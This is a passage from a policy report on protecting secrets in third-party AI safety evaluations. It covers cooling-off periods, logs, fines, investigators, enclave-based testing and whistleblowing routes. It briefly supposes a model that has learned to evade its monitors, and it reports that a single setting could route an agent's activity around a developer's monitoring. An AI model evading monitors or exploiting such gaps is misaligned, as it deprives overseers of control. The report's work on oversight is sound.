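A cooling-off period is meant to stop an inspector from joining a rival while the secrets they learned are still current. The US rule for bank examiners covers only the examined bank and its owners. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a rule for AI inspectors could also cover the developer's competitors, which have more to gain from its secrets.

At the illustrative rate used earlier, a training secret would lose half its value every four months. A six-month wait would then remove about 65 percent of its original value, and another six months would remove only about 23 percent of the original value. A longer wait also would not stop a friend like Gross from supplying new secrets.

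An unpaid wait costs the evaluator nothing directly, but it makes the job less attractive to anyone who might later want to work for a developer. A paid wait is fairer to staff, and its cost is easy to estimate:

extra cost as a share of payroll = share of staff who leave for developers each year × length of the wait in years × share of salary paid

In a hypothetical case where a third of an evaluator's staff left for developers each year, and each waited a year on full pay before starting there, the evaluator's payroll would rise by a third. A small nonprofit would struggle to pay that. If the developers paid instead, inspectors would depend on them for a year's income. Evaluators already differ in who funds them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work but has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a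 plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

A contract may not be enough to enforce the waiting period. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all based in California, which voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job in their field. Congress could impose one by statute, as it did for bank examiners.

Recusal is less burdensome. An inspector who begins talking to a developer about a job stops inspecting that developer and its rivals until the talks end. This also reduces the temptation to soften a report. But a team of six loses one inspector each time, and inspectors may object that recusing themselves reveals to their employer that they want to leave.

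Keeping recruits away from certain work at their new employer is harder. Goldman could have kept Bansal off Bank A's affairs because it knew which bank he had examined. A developer that hires an inspector may not know which projects to keep her away from, and she can't tell it without revealing the methods of the developer she inspected. The evaluator could send the new employer a list of broad topics she should not work on, but the list might exclude her from much of the work she was hired to do.

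### Former colleagues and separate teams

Limiting contact between former and serving inspectors would address leaks through friends, which mattered more in the Goldman case than the change of job. The Fed's 2016 rule, which bars staff from discussing official business with recently departed officers, could be a model. A version for AI inspectors could cover every former inspector and all unpublished information about developers.

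Such a rule costs little money, but nobody can check what friends say to each other in private. Researchers would reasonably object to a complete ban on contact, because AI safety is a small field and people still write papers together after changing employers. A narrower ban would mostly help people who already want to keep secrets.

Training can also help inspectors avoid leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes individual sessions in which new staff practise answering sensitive questions. METR warns them not to confirm that it *lacks* access to something, because an outsider can work out the rest by elimination. Lacker needed this kind of habit when Medley's analyst called. METR also warns staff about meeting titles that appear on room displays, and about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

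Separate teams for rival developers would address the risk that an inspector carries one company's secrets to another. METR already does some of this by letting only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model use it or see its replies. They refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which company made it. The Fed cases don't directly test this safeguard, because none involved an examiner who carried secrets between banks while still working for the Fed.

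The main cost of assigning each inspector to only one developer is staff. An evaluator with six inspectors at each of three developers would need 18 people who could not cover for one another. Developers have already discussed this kind of separation. Evaluators have reason to resist it because few people are qualified and comparing companies is one of the most useful things evaluators do. They could keep some of the benefit of comparison by asking every developer the same long list of questions at the same time. A developer could then learn that a problem was worth checking without learning which rival had it.

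### Checking files before an inspector leaves

Activity logs are most useful against inspectors who copy files in bulk. The developer supplies the computers, gives each inspector access only to the systems the assessment needs, and records what they open, print or send. Lawyers in US patent cases already work under similar limits. According to Charnock and colleagues, these lawyers read an opponent's source code on the opponent's secured computers, cannot take copies away, and have every inspection logged.

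Logs prevent little unless someone reads them in time. Nobody resolved the retiring Board employee's 279 alerts before the employee left. A better procedure would be to end an inspector's access a few days before they leave, resolve every alert while they can still answer questions, and record the reasons. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General found that the Board's three programmes for unclassified information had no process for following up on how cases ended.

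At five minutes each, 279 alerts would take about 23 hours to review. The 8,000 alerts from the employee who left in 2022 would take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work, so reviewers would have to group similar files and check samples. The reviewer should come from outside both the inspector's team and the part of the company under assessment, because in 2022 the Board mistakenly relied on the employee's own division.

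Evaluators have good reason to object to detailed logs, because a developer that reads them can see what the inspectors suspect and prepare its answers. An outside custodian could hold the logs and release them only after a suspicious transfer. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion also included having the companies' own employees watch embedded teams at work. This could deter theft, but it would also discourage employees from speaking openly. METR, by contrast, has asked for private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Logging files but leaving conversations private would be less secure than monitoring both, but employees could speak more openly.

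### Penalties for the firm that receives a secret

An inspector has less reason to bring secrets to a new employer if the employer doesn't want them. Regulators fined Goldman partly for its own weak controls. A similar rule for AI would make a developer liable if it used a rival's secrets, or if it hired inspectors without taking reasonable steps to keep such secrets out.

The size of the fine matters less than the difference between the fines for reporting and for concealing a leak. A firm that discovers one, and cares only about money, will report it if

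fine after reporting < chance of discovery × fine after concealment

A published discount on fines for prompt reporting would give firms a better reason to report leaks. Suppose regulators have a 10 percent chance of discovering a concealed leak and would then fine the firm $200 million. Concealment would cost the firm $20 million on average, so it would not report the leak if it expected a $50 million fine after reporting. Goldman reported Bansal within weeks and still received two large fines, which other firms may have noticed.

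Rewards could go to individuals as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, so a $50 million fine would yield $5 million to $15 million. A similar reward could go to people in the position of Romanoff, the Goldman partner who reported Bansal without being rewarded. Developers would probably object that large rewards invite false claims. Claims about leaked ideas would also be hard to judge, because two companies can independently arrive at the same training method, so rewards would work better for leaks of copied files.

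### An investigator with access to the records

After the Medley leak, the OIG could not obtain the internal review's notes or final report, and Lacker's incomplete account went uncorrected for more than two years. An investigator of AI leaks would need the right to examine logs, messages and devices and to interview staff at both the developer and the evaluator. The two organisations could name the investigator in their contract before any leak and agree to report suspected leaks within a day or two.

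Investigators can lack access they need even when a developer invites them in. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, they could not question the model involved or directly inspect some of the relevant infrastructure data.

A standing investigator would need a retainer and would be one more person who could leak. Developers would also worry about having to hand over the investigator's reports in lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Evaluators would want to protect employees who had spoken to them in confidence, so the investigator might need a judge's or arbitrator's approval to read interview notes.

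A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a private investigator could not make a rival developer or a research firm like Medley hand over its messages. Only a public authority with legal powers could do that, and even the federal investigators in the Medley case reportedly had trouble with the firm's claim to be a news organisation.

### Testing a model without holding it

Technical safeguards mainly protect model weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combines confidential computing, a standard interface for analysis and a controlled channel for results.

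Confidential computing runs software in an enclave, a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip, which signs a digital fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. The developer sends in the model, and the evaluator sends in the test questions, only after both have checked that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The computer's owner can switch the enclave off but should not be able to read its contents.

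An evaluator could use the interface to study signals from inside the model, such as the patterns that appear when it gives a false answer, without receiving the weights. The channel would limit how much data left the enclave. As an illustration, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If the channel released one gigabyte per assessment, an evaluator would need at least 1,000 assessments to copy it all. The limit would do little to protect training methods, because a finding such as "that technique failed" takes up only a few dozen bytes and an inspector can remember it.

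Only part of this design has had a trial:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Test a public model on public questions in an enclave | Done by 2024 with GPT-2, an old and small model |
| Test a company's private model on private questions | Done in 2026 with a small Google model |
| Study the inside of a model through a standard interface | Proposed; the interface still needs building and testing |
| Control the release of results from such a study | Proposed |
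| Run the largest models across many protected chips | Planned |

In the GPT-2 trial, the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK institute. The test itself took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

The Google test was more demanding. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had seen before, about subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The enclave hid the questions from Google, which could otherwise have trained on them, and AVERI did not need to hold the weights. But Google kept some of its code secret, so AVERI could not check all the software. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. The paper, half of whose authors work at Google, does not report any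 attempt to break the system.

The ICML proposal calls confidential computing "production-ready", but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that secure evaluations of this kind might be feasible in one to four years and might need new chips, and that their resistance to deliberate attack is unclear. Both could be right, because a system that works for ordinary customers may still fail against a foreign intelligence service.

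The computing overhead seems manageable. Trask and colleagues put it below 5 percent and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. Evaluators may object more to the loss of flexibility, since an interface supports only the kinds of query its designers planned for. While working at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting could route an AI agent's activity around the company's monitoring. It discovered this by studying the company's own systems, which an enclave containing only a model would not have included.

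A simpler controlled tool is already in use for another kind of data, users' conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how three outside groups, including METR, analysed roughly 250,000 conversations with this tool, which was designed to protect users' privacy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those developers have put in place.

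### Passing findings to other bodies

Onward sharing can expose a finding to many more people than the inspection did. The sender can limit this by choosing what each recipient gets, but different recipients need different things:

| Form | A technical agency | A legislature | A foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Loses nothing | Gets more detail than most members can use | Loses nothing |
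| Summary | Cannot check the tests or repeat them | Loses little unless members dispute the finding | Must trust the sender's judgment |
| Read-only viewing | Cannot run its own analysis | Members may not have time to attend, or advisers with them | Cannot consult its experts at home |
| Copy marked by recipient | Loses little | Members may hesitate to quote it | Loses little, but can be blamed for a leak |

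A summary is the safest thing to give most recipients, because they can't leak details they never received, but they have to trust whoever wrote it. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, relied substantially on non-public evidence, as METR noted in its review, so most readers had to trust the company's summaries of it. A legislator deciding whether to hold a hearing probably wouldn't need to see that evidence, but an agency deciding whether to stop a model's release would.

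Read-only viewing lets recipients examine the evidence without keeping a copy. Charnock and colleagues note that European Central Bank inspectors already work with read-only access to banks' systems. Viewing rooms take staff and time to run, and visitors can still remember short secrets.

Marking each recipient's copy with small differences in wording makes a leaker easier to identify. Suppose a report has eight places where either of two wordings would do. The sender can produce 2⁸, or 256, different versions, enough for 200 recipients. A newspaper quote that contains three of those places would narrow the suspects to about 25. The method fails if the leaker paraphrases, as Bansal did when he put Fed material into slides, or if two recipients compare copies and find the differences. A skilled leaker could also imitate another recipient's version. Marks are weak evidence on their own, but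 they take little effort to add to other safeguards.

### When an inspector finds a danger

The rules that would stop an inspector from selling a secret would also make it hard for her to prove a danger to anyone else. Suppose she finds that a model has learned to evade its monitors, and the developer's managers delay acting. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, cannot take documents away, and knows that the company logs every file she opens. Carmen Segarra faced a similar problem at the New York Fed and responded by secretly recording meetings.

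OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October illustrates why employees may fear even authorised contact with inspectors. One of them, Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR. He said that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing (Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the company suspected the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

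Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Written reasons and an independent appeal would cost a developer very little, and they would help innocent people clear their names and show other employees what they may safely discuss.

Charnock and colleagues propose that an inspector with a serious finding first tell a named senior employee responsible for safety. If the response were inadequate, she could go to the board or another independent body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. Her contract would exempt these reports from its secrecy rules and protect her from retaliation by the developer or her own employer. Adding deadlines would keep a manager from blocking a report by leaving it unanswered.

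Three designated officials would raise the yearly chance of a leak only slightly, by about 0.3 percentage points at the invented rate used earlier (0.1 percent per recipient per year).

Developers may still refuse to include a government agency while inspections are voluntary, because a report could lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. Board members may not be independent enough to act. An agency may lack the power to act on a finding or the staff to understand it.

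The law fills only some of these gaps. The immunity in US trade secrets law covers confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking, but a developer could build a dangerous model without breaking any law. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious risks, but probably not an inspector employed by an outside nonprofit. Anonymity offers little protection either, because a developer hosting six inspectors could easily guess which one had complained.
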